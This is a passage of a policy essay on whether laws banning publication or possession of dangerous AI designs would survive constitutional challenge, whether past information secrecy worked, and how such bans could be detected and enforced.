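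The panel rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because playing a score is always expressive, while running a program often is not. An act is not speech just because it could teach somebody something. Robbing a bank could show someone how to do it, but nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank. The panel added that the First Amendment does not automatically invalidate laws against distributing destructive computer viruses. It also compared code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated more like a compass than a book, even though charts convey information.

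The plaintiffs lost because their complaint left out necessary details. It listed many types of file without explaining which ones New Jersey had banned. Some were plain-text notes about federal gun laws, and the state law does not ban such notes. The complaint also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but gave no facts a court could use to check this. The trial judge had offered to let the plaintiffs add the missing details, and they declined.

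The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were. The New York Law Journal headline *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the opinion. Everytown, a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, carries the article on its website. Cody Wilson of Defense Distributed told Courthouse News that the company had described what its files did and that the judges had evaded the question.

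The judges did reject a claim that the law was too vague to obey. The law covers digital models that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun, and the plaintiffs objected that a file one programmer can use may be useless to another. The panel answered that the law specifies a kind of file and a function, and that a jury can decide whether a given file performs that function. A ban on AI model weights trained to design nerve agents specifies a function in the same way. A ban on research that would "significantly" raise capabilities, the term in MIRI's draft agreement, is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because even experts may disagree about what fact the prosecutor has to prove.

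### The request for Supreme Court review

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026. On 26 June the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review, which Justice Samuel Alito granted, and they filed on 10 August. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit considers it when judging the government's reasons for a restriction, while the Third Circuit requires a developer to address it before the government has to give any reasons. The petition compares code to threats and incitement, which the Supreme Court analyses as speech despite their practical effects. It also cites a federal trial court in Florida that adopted the Third Circuit's approach two weeks after the ruling.

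New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to Defense Distributed's petition. The Supreme Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the official docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The docket listed no decision at the start of December. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the court turns down most petitions. Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records that it turned down an earlier one from the same company against the State Department. The new petition also asks whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and the justices could answer that without deciding the question about code.

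### One training method in three forms

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build AI models but not the weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, and students learn them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses a model's billions of weights one by one, and they are instructions for a machine, not a person.

Suppose a team invents a method that halves the cost of training a model to find software flaws. The team writes a paper about the method and a program that carries it out, and the program produces a file of weights. The courts have not ruled on a case like this, so the table shows how their reasoning seems to apply.

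| Form | Sixth Circuit (*Junger*) | Second Circuit (*Corley*) | Third Circuit (*Defense Distributed*) | Mark and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Speech | Speech | Speech | Protected |
| Source code | Speech | Speech if it informs other programmers | Depends on how people use it | Probably protected |
| Weights | Unclear, since the ruling concerned source code | Unclear, since programmers can hardly read them | Probably not speech unless the team shows an expressive use | Probably not protected |

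The paper is the easy case because a ban on publishing it would have to pass at least strict scrutiny, and an order blocking publication in advance would have to meet something like the Pentagon Papers standard. Mark and Scher add that courts might protect company research less than university research.

The Third Circuit might or might not treat the source code as protected speech, depending on how it is used. If the team posts it so that other researchers can check the paper's results, it resembles the code in *Bernstein*. If the same code only runs inside a company's data centre, the company would struggle to show that it communicates anything to anyone.

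Weights are the hardest design information to defend as speech, but the argument against protecting them has gaps. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it. According to the Third Circuit, however, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code in *Bernstein* because it had no evidence about how people used it. The *Corley* court presumed that object code can be speech. A developer might also show that researchers exchange weights to study how models work.

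Developers can also argue that a ban on general-purpose weights might burden everyone who writes with language models, even if nobody reads the weights themselves. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text written with these models. The ban might be similar to a special state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 although paper and ink express nothing by themselves. This argument is much weaker for a model trained only to attack software.

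A US ban on releasing the weights of specific dangerous models therefore has a fair chance of surviving in court, but a ban on publishing or teaching training methods would probably be struck down. This is a serious problem for MIRI's draft agreement, which depends on stopping the spread of methods. Joining a treaty would not solve it, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protections for individuals.

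### Possession at home

A ban on possession raises a different issue because someone who only keeps a file isn't communicating with anyone. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, although it had long allowed states to ban the sale of obscene material. It held that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" what to read or watch.

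Georgia had argued that such films might lead people to commit sexual offences. The court replied that a state could not ban possession of them for that reason, just as it could not ban possession of chemistry books because readers might distil spirits at home. The comparison fits AI designs fairly well. If a state cannot punish possession of obscene films, even though it may ban their sale, it should have more difficulty punishing possession of a scientific paper.

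But the court said in a footnote that states could still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. It took no position on laws against keeping documents that could be used to injure the United States, but accepted that there might be "compelling reasons" for such laws. In later cases, the court refused to extend *Stanley* to people who imported obscene material or sent it through the post. So even if people had a right to keep an AI design, a law could still forbid them to supply it to others.

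*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) reached the opposite result. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of a boy in Clyde Osborne's home. The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's ban on possessing such pictures by six votes to three, though it ordered a new trial because of a mistake in the jury instructions. The court reasoned that Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures, not trying to control Osborne's thoughts, and that punishing possession would shrink the market that paid for the abuse. It added that the pictures' continued existence harmed the victims, and that offenders used the pictures to persuade other children to take part.

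The two cases differ mainly in where the harm comes from. In *Osborne*, someone had abused a child to make the material, and each copy prolonged the injury. In *Stanley*, the state feared what the owner might do later. An image generator trained on photographs of real abuse is fairly close to the material in *Osborne*. The comparison is weaker if its maker used only lawful pictures, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real children.

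A model for designing chemical weapons resembles the material in *Stanley*, since nobody has to be hurt to make it and the danger lies in future misuse. The government would argue that preventing thousands of deaths is a far more compelling reason for a ban than preventing the vague effects Georgia had predicted. That argument might succeed if the law defined the banned models narrowly, particularly if prosecutors also had to prove that the owner intended to use the model as a weapon. If weights are not speech, *Stanley* does not apply to them, and a legislature could treat them much as it treats guns and drugs, though it could not treat a paper in a researcher's desk that way.

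### What an agency may do without Congress

A rule that respects free speech can still fail if the agency lacks the authority to make it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power stations when it tried to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The court held that this phrase did not clearly authorise the agency to restructure the energy market.

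Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still consider an agency's view, especially if it is well reasoned and consistently held.

Mark and Scher are certain that the doctrine would apply to a system for approving AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to support his 2023 executive order on AI. Congress designed that law to secure supplies for national defence, while an AI rule would restrict access to something that anyone can copy. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before his successor revoked it, so the issue remains untested.

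Export controls have a firmer basis in the Export Control Reform Act. But the Commerce Department abandoned its earlier view when it treated online access as an export in its order to Anthropic. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would owe that new interpretation little deference.

Even if Congress granted new authority, rulemaking would still be slow. An agency that writes an important rule normally sends the draft to the White House for up to 90 days, takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, and sends the final version back for up to another 90. These steps can take 240 days, or about eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would halve in that time, so a threshold that was sensible in the first draft could be out of date when the rule took effect.

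The agency also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to send the same questions to ten or more developers. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days, including the White House's final 60-day review. Some of this work could overlap with the rulemaking. A court can strike down a rushed rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or cannot explain its choice.

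Agencies can issue rules faster by skipping public comment, which they may do for rules on military and foreign affairs or when they have "good cause". US aviation authorities did this in 2003 for a rule that kept people they considered security risks from holding pilots' licences, citing good cause. A 2012 audit found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without public comment. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and one judge blocked the government's COVID-19 mask rule for transport partly because officials had misused it. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to write exemptions into any AI law. This would help officials keep up with the technology, but it would also remove the stage at which outsiders can point out that a definition covers harmless research.

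### The European approach

European courts would ask similar questions in a different order. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, protects the freedom to receive and impart information as well as to hold opinions. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied it to the means of transmitting information, such as satellite dishes. A developer would therefore have a good chance of showing that Article 10 covers model weights without first proving that they express an idea. The court has apparently not ruled on model weights.

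Most of the argument would concern the government's justification. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security or the prevention of crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The court takes this last phrase to require a pressing social need and a proportionate measure. National authorities have some latitude in judging both. Under this test, a court could consider together how dangerous a model is, how many people use it lawfully, how severe the penalty is, and whether a milder rule would work.

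Europe is also less hostile to prior restraints. When British newspapers challenged court orders that stopped them from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the European court held in 1991 that the Convention does not forbid such orders but requires judges to examine them with great care. It accepted the orders for the period before the book was published in the United States, but found them unjustified after that. The same reasoning would make it hard to defend a ban on publishing weights that are already available abroad.

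Legal certainty matters most for a possession offence. People must be able to tell from the law, with advice if necessary, what it forbids. When defendants argued that section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act was too vague, the English Court of Appeal held in *R v. K* (2008) that it covers only documents likely to give practical help to a terrorist, not propaganda. In *Jobe v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European court rejected a complaint from a man prosecuted under that section. The court relied partly on the requirement that a defendant know what kind of information he has, and on the defence of reasonable excuse.

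The UK's offence for child abuse image generators would probably pass this test, because its object is narrow and lawful uses are rare. A ban on possessing any model that could help make a weapon would be much harder to justify, because it would cover many innocent users, few of whom could tell whether their copy was illegal. UK judges, however, cannot strike down an act of Parliament that violates the Convention. They can only declare the conflict and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

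### The ruling that would settle it

If the Supreme Court hears the printed-gun case, its ruling may settle less than either side hopes. If the Court adopts *Junger*'s rule, lower courts will still have to decide whether New Jersey had good enough reasons for its law. If it adopts the Third Circuit's approach, AI developers could still try to show that their weights communicate something.

A clear answer would require a developer or user to challenge a ban on publishing or possessing the weights of a particular kind of model, and both sides to present evidence of what people do with that model. If the Supreme Court held that weights are not speech, Congress could ban their possession with few constitutional obstacles beyond fair notice and fair procedure. If it held that they are speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, licensing requirements for the most dangerous models would probably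 survive. Under strict scrutiny, Congress could restrict only narrowly defined models, and only with strong evidence of the danger.

None of these outcomes would let the government suppress a paper on training methods. To allow that, the court would have to accept a prior restraint where the harm is catastrophic but neither immediate nor certain, and the Pentagon Papers decision gives it little reason to do so. Either ruling could also take many years. Defense Distributed first sued in July 2018, and when the Third Circuit dismissed its claims more than seven years later, no court in the case had decided whether its files were speech.

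## Whether restricting information has worked before

A law on AI designs could be upheld in court and still fail because the information spreads anyway. Scientists and governments have tried to restrict dangerous information several times since 1939, with mixed results. Judging those attempts requires separating the effect of secrecy from the effect of other obstacles, such as a shortage of materials, that would have slowed people down even if they had had the information.

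### Leo Szilard and the fission papers

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear secrecy years before the discovery of fission. In 1933, soon after fleeing the Nazis for England, he saw that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

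In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that researchers had split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. He and his friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on the subject. Under their plan, researchers would still send papers to journals to establish who came first, but the journals would delay printing them and the laboratories would share manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but then agreed to follow the majority. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support.

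Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris refused. His team wanted to publish first, partly to raise money for research on nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. A mistaken press report also made them think that the Americans had already published the key result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, ending Szilard's pact after less than a month. Weart credits this paper with prompting official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

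A second attempt was more successful. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked American journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject, without any government involvement. In June, however, the *Physical Review* also printed a paper from Berkeley that revealed an important step towards plutonium. The physicists who wrote it had not noticed the connection with fission, so they saw no reason to hold it back.

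### The graphite measurement

The most famous result Szilard helped keep secret was about carbon. A reactor of the kind both sides wanted needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs few neutrons, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption. Germany gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart suggests that publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war, and Mark and Scher cite a similar account in their work on classifying AI research.

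Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe's figure was about 20% too high because he relied on an inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, but Fermi's team relied on the same value. Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any graphite Fermi's team considered. By the corrected figures, it absorbed almost twice as many neutrons as the graphite made for the first American reactor.

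The Germans also found the impurity without American help. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of every kind of coke. The American programme found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and got the highest wartime priority for turning it into graphite.

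Knowing that graphite could work might still have encouraged the German army to look harder for a supply. Although MIRI now wants to restrict AI research, its *New report* (2015) concludes only that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project, and that it may not have made much difference. The carbon result stayed secret during the war, but the shortage of good coke probably held Germany back more.

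### Designing a bomb from public sources

After the Second World War the United States kept bomb designs secret by law, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, had passed detailed information to Soviet agents. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The supply of uranium also limited how fast the programme could move.

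American officials then wanted to know whether a country could develop a nuclear weapon without spies. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a project called the Nth Country Experiment. It asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from public sources alone. When they wanted to test something, they described the experiment in writing, and experts with access to secret data told them what would have happened. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

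John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student, spent only a few months on his design in 1976. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no secret information and graded his work an A. Nobody built either design, and the Livermore team got answers about its imaginary experiments that a real country would have had to work out for itself. Even so, the two cases suggest that by the 1960s secrecy could no longer stop competent people from producing a basic design.

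People who obtained a nuclear weapon design could not make a bomb from it without enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States spent more than 80% of its wartime bomb project's money on the plants that produced these materials, and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Libya bought documents on warhead design from a Pakistani smuggling network, but when it gave up its programme in 2003 it had not produced the material for a weapon.

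Mark and Scher write that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there has been no widely publicised report of a terrorist group having one. They suggest that legal secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this record. That is possible, because a weapon small enough for a missile is harder to design than a crude bomb, and test data are valuable. But the scarcity of fissile material would explain the record fairly well even if every basic design had been public since 1945.

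### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption is a closer comparison with AI methods because it needs no rare material. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it, though officials let mass-market software leave the country with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, so an attacker needs at most about 1.1 trillion attempts to find it. The 128-bit keys allowed within the United States have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. Netscape therefore offered one browser to Americans and a version with weaker encryption to everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

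Strong encryption spread despite US export rules. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

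American companies complained that they were losing sales to those products, and Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger were fighting the rules in court. In January 2000 the government largely gave up. Companies could now export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, and people could post source code online if they notified officials.

For most of the 1990s, export controls on encryption left many people abroad using the weak encryption that came with their software, but anyone who made an effort could get something stronger. A control on AI designs that worked this way would inconvenience ordinary users more than determined attackers. The weak encryption was still causing problems in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could make many websites that still supported it fall back on it, and then read supposedly secure traffic.

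Secrecy about the underlying mathematics sometimes lasted longer. Between 1970 and 1974, staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics published the same ideas from 1976, without knowing of the British work. IBM researchers found a powerful way to attack ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics first published it in 1990.

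These secrets lasted partly because so few outsiders were working on ciphers. If each competing group has a 10% chance per year of finding an idea independently, the average wait until one of *n* groups finds it is roughly 1/(0.1 × *n*) years, which is five years for two groups and three months for forty. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows why a secret that lasted for years in the small field of 1970s cryptography might last only months in AI.

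### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. In December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the genetic changes. Only people with a good reason to see the full details would receive them.

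That plan required a system for deciding who had a good reason, and none existed. Health officials in countries with outbreaks wanted the details to watch for similar changes in wild viruses. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay. The US board then looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind in March, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

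The Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and got the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the restriction delayed full publication by about six months at most. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015. It remains unclear whether a European government can require a licence for a scientific paper of this kind.

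Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. They may have been less dangerous than the board feared, or the work may be too difficult for anyone without a specialist laboratory, so the lack of known misuse does not show that the six-month delay helped. A voluntary pause on the experiments lasted longer than the delay. Flu researchers announced it in January 2012 for 60 days and kept it up for a year. Pausing the experiments was easier than hiding the results because few laboratories could do such work and many of them depended on the same funders.

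### How AI know-how gets out

AI companies already keep two main kinds of secrets, model weights and algorithmic insights, which leak in different ways. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may also be on laptops, in chat messages, on a whiteboard and in the heads of everyone who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. The six that they added to an earlier RAND list of ways to steal weights include watching a screen, drawing an employee into conversation and learning from former staff.

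Former staff are especially hard to control. A researcher who changes jobs takes her knowledge with her, and she may not realise that a habit she picked up at one company is a trade secret. California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the weakest attackers, such as one person with a few days and $1,000, could exploit former employees. In 2025 US prosecutors accused a Chinese engineer of uploading technical secrets from an American technology company before leaving to start his own. He allegedly took files, which leave evidence that a conversation usually doesn't.

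Researchers also give insights away at conferences and in papers, because their careers depend on showing what they have done. Some do so by accident, because they may not see what their paper reveals to someone working on a different problem, as happened with the Berkeley physicists in 1940.

Products also reveal insights. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but hid its full reasoning from users. About four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with open weights and a paper on its training. Competitors had learned from o1 that the approach worked, which is often the most useful thing to know. They can also use distillation to copy some of a product's abilities.

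Stopping determined foreign intelligence services would require extreme measures. At the highest of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would work in isolated buildings, would not work from home, and might live on site and face travel restrictions. Staff on one sensitive project could not work on another, and might not know who did. Wartime Los Alamos had guards, fences and censors who read the mail, and Fuchs still passed on its secrets. Its scientists accepted those conditions during a world war, but many AI researchers could move to a competitor instead.

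### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long secrecy delays public access. The leading American companies keep their weights and most of their methods secret. If developers of open models match them after a few months, secrecy has caused a delay of a few months at most.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. That same month, according to National Law Review, US government evaluators judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July they found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about four months before it, in February.

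Secrecy may account for only part of this gap, because the leading companies also have more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train the best models grows about fivefold each year. Better algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Four months of growth multiplies it by 15^(1/3), or about 2.5, and eight months by 15^(2/3), or about 6. A developer that knew every secret method but had only a sixth of the leaders' computing power could therefore still be eight months behind, and secrecy about methods would account for none of that delay.

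The gap may also understate what secrecy could do. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a method may stay secret for longer than release dates suggest. They also sell access to their models, which lets competitors study and distil them. A government that kept a model off the market would prevent this. Developers of open models may tune them to do well on popular tests, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are.

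The measure also averages many tasks, while a law on dangerous designs would target particular abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws. Open models might trail by a year on one ability and hardly at all on another. The gap could also widen for reasons unrelated to American secrecy. If China adopts its proposed export controls and officials refuse to clear new open releases, the best open-weight models may fall further behind even though Chinese companies have equally good models of their own.

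### When secrecy has bought time

Restrictions have worked best when few people could reproduce the secret, outsiders did not know that the idea worked, using it also required something scarce, and few people had a lawful need for the information. These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are only a rough guide. The table applies them to three of those cases and to AI.

| Condition | US fission research, 1940 | Encryption, 1990s | H5N1 papers, 2012 | Unreleased AI weights | AI training methods |
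|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people could soon reproduce it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for some months | No |
| Outsiders do not know that it works | Mostly | No | No | Only until the company shows the model to others | Only until a product reveals it |
| Users also need something scarce | Yes, nuclear materials | No | Yes, a specialist laboratory | Partly, chips | Partly, chips, data and engineers |
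| Few people have a lawful need for it | Yes | No | No, health officials wanted it | Depends on the model | No |

Encryption met none of the conditions, and the controls on it collapsed. Training methods are not much easier to control, because thousands of people work on them and any successful product draws attention to them. The main difference is that a method for building frontier models is of little use without many chips. Chips are therefore AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but an imperfect one, because the number needed for a given result keeps falling.

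Unreleased weights are the best candidate for secrecy because they are too large to memorise, only a few people need direct access to them, and a competitor who knows the model exists still has to train its own. A law that kept such weights secret could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but only for about as long as someone else takes to train and release an equally capable model.

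*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, people acquire a dangerous AI ability if it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more people do so, and the authorities have to watch more people even if the rules stay the same. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost for a while. Sytsma would use that time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have spread.

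Four to eight months is enough for some defences, such as the head start US officials gave critical infrastructure operators with Mythos 5. Others take longer, such as the US policy on screening DNA orders, which does not take full effect until October 2027. If a company had announced a dangerous biological model on the day the government issued that policy, an open-weight equivalent might have appeared several months before every certified supplier had to comply.

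## Whether a ban on holding AI designs could be detected and enforced

The delay that secrecy can provide depends on companies guarding files they already want to protect. A ban on possession would also apply to people who want to keep a forbidden design, and the authorities would need a way to find out that they had one.

### What inspectors could look for

Nuclear inspectors can look for physical evidence, because making plutonium or enriched uranium takes large plants and both materials give off radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, measures how much material a plant holds and compares the result with the plant's records. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

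A portable drive that holds model weights looks like any other, and its owner can encrypt it. Copying weights leaves the original intact, so checking the stock would not reveal a theft as it could with plutonium. Nobody can recall a released model, and inspectors would have nothing to examine if someone had memorised an insight.

Police find known child abuse images on seized computers by their hashes, short codes that software calculates from each file's contents. They can look for known AI models the same way, but changing a single weight changes the hash, and users often compress or retrain the models they download. Examiners could instead look for weights that approximately match, but only after they had found the drive and unlocked it.

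A possession ban would work best against people who deal in designs openly. A website that hosts forbidden weights has an address, and a company has premises, staff and money to lose. Police would mostly find private copies while searching a computer for some other reason.

Using an AI design is easier to detect than possessing one, because training or running a large model takes chips and electricity. Much of the dispute about enforcement therefore concerns how many chips a violator needs.

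### How few chips a new method can take

MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much AI research could be done on hardware of about that size. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that went into the main training of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations, adding up the computing for every model the researchers had trained, including those used only for comparison. He also estimated the speed of their hardware, which depends on the number and type of chips.

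The table gives some of his estimates, with the hardware converted into H100s at his rate of about 10^15 operations per second each.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the architecture of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
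| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the transformer without changing its result | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

About half of the 36 innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, and about half took fewer than the roughly 10^21 operations that Scher estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-2. At the speed MIRI's figures imply, eight H100s would perform that many operations in a day and a half.

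MIRI priced eight H100s at about $250,000 in 2025. A server holding them draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Scher calls clusters below this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all, though he has not analysed the question in depth.

Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports MIRI's view that an agreement must restrict research too, but it also makes that restriction harder to enforce. If half of the research fits on machines that nobody can find, inspectors cannot stop that half by searching for hardware.

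The true requirements may be higher than these figures. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed their failures and much of the later testing on large models. He had no access to closed companies' secret innovations, and he left out methods applied after the main training. The requirements have also grown each year, by about 2.5-fold in number of operations and 2.1-fold in hardware, excluding innovations that took negligible computing. If those trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide. But researchers under a cap would probably adapt by running smaller experiments or running them for longer.

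### Why small experiments can mislead

Someone who invents a method on eight chips may not be able to tell how valuable it would be at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time. They trained small versions of both and found that the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach an easy target for predicting text, and about 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the amounts of computing used for training in 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of about 350.

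The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended too little data for large models, partly because they had experimented only on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. They infer that limits on computing could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, because a breakthrough may look like a minor improvement in a small test.

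Their experiments were also small, with models of up to 29 million parameters, so the figure of 350 depends on a very long extrapolation. They did not study reasoning models or other recent advances. The history of the transformer also suggests that small experiments can be enough. Its inventors used eight chips with a combined speed less than a tenth of an H100's, and the transformer still beat the best translation systems of the time.

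A more recent example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to about a minute and a half, according to *Aster* (2026). The contest also produced Muon, an entrant's rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot AI later used it successfully to train Kimi K2, a much larger, leading model.

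Using such a method at full scale still takes a lot of hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) presents DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better algorithms can partly make up for weaker chips. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours of training, compared with 31 million for a comparable Llama model on better chips. But even 2.8 million chip-hours would take eight chips 40 years. Chip controls are therefore much better at stopping someone from using a new method at full scale than from inventing it.

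### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 catalogue is the fullest list of ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on AI research. He designed it around MIRI's ban on research, not a ban on possession, and considers three kinds of violator: governments running secret projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups acting on conviction. The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups.

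| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower channels, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, review of research plans, tests for unexplained gains in ability |
| Checking what declared chips do | 5 | Review of training for new methods, monitoring of what users ask AI models to do, lists of approved models |
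| Non-proliferation | 3 | Securing algorithms and data, stopping the development or spread of AI systems that can do AI research |

Whistleblower channels would let people report secret projects safely, and perhaps anonymously. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scientists in secret government projects would need stronger protection, so he suggests offering them and their families asylum. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find covert projects. But whistleblowers can only report projects they know about, and a researcher working alone with a few chips may have told nobody.

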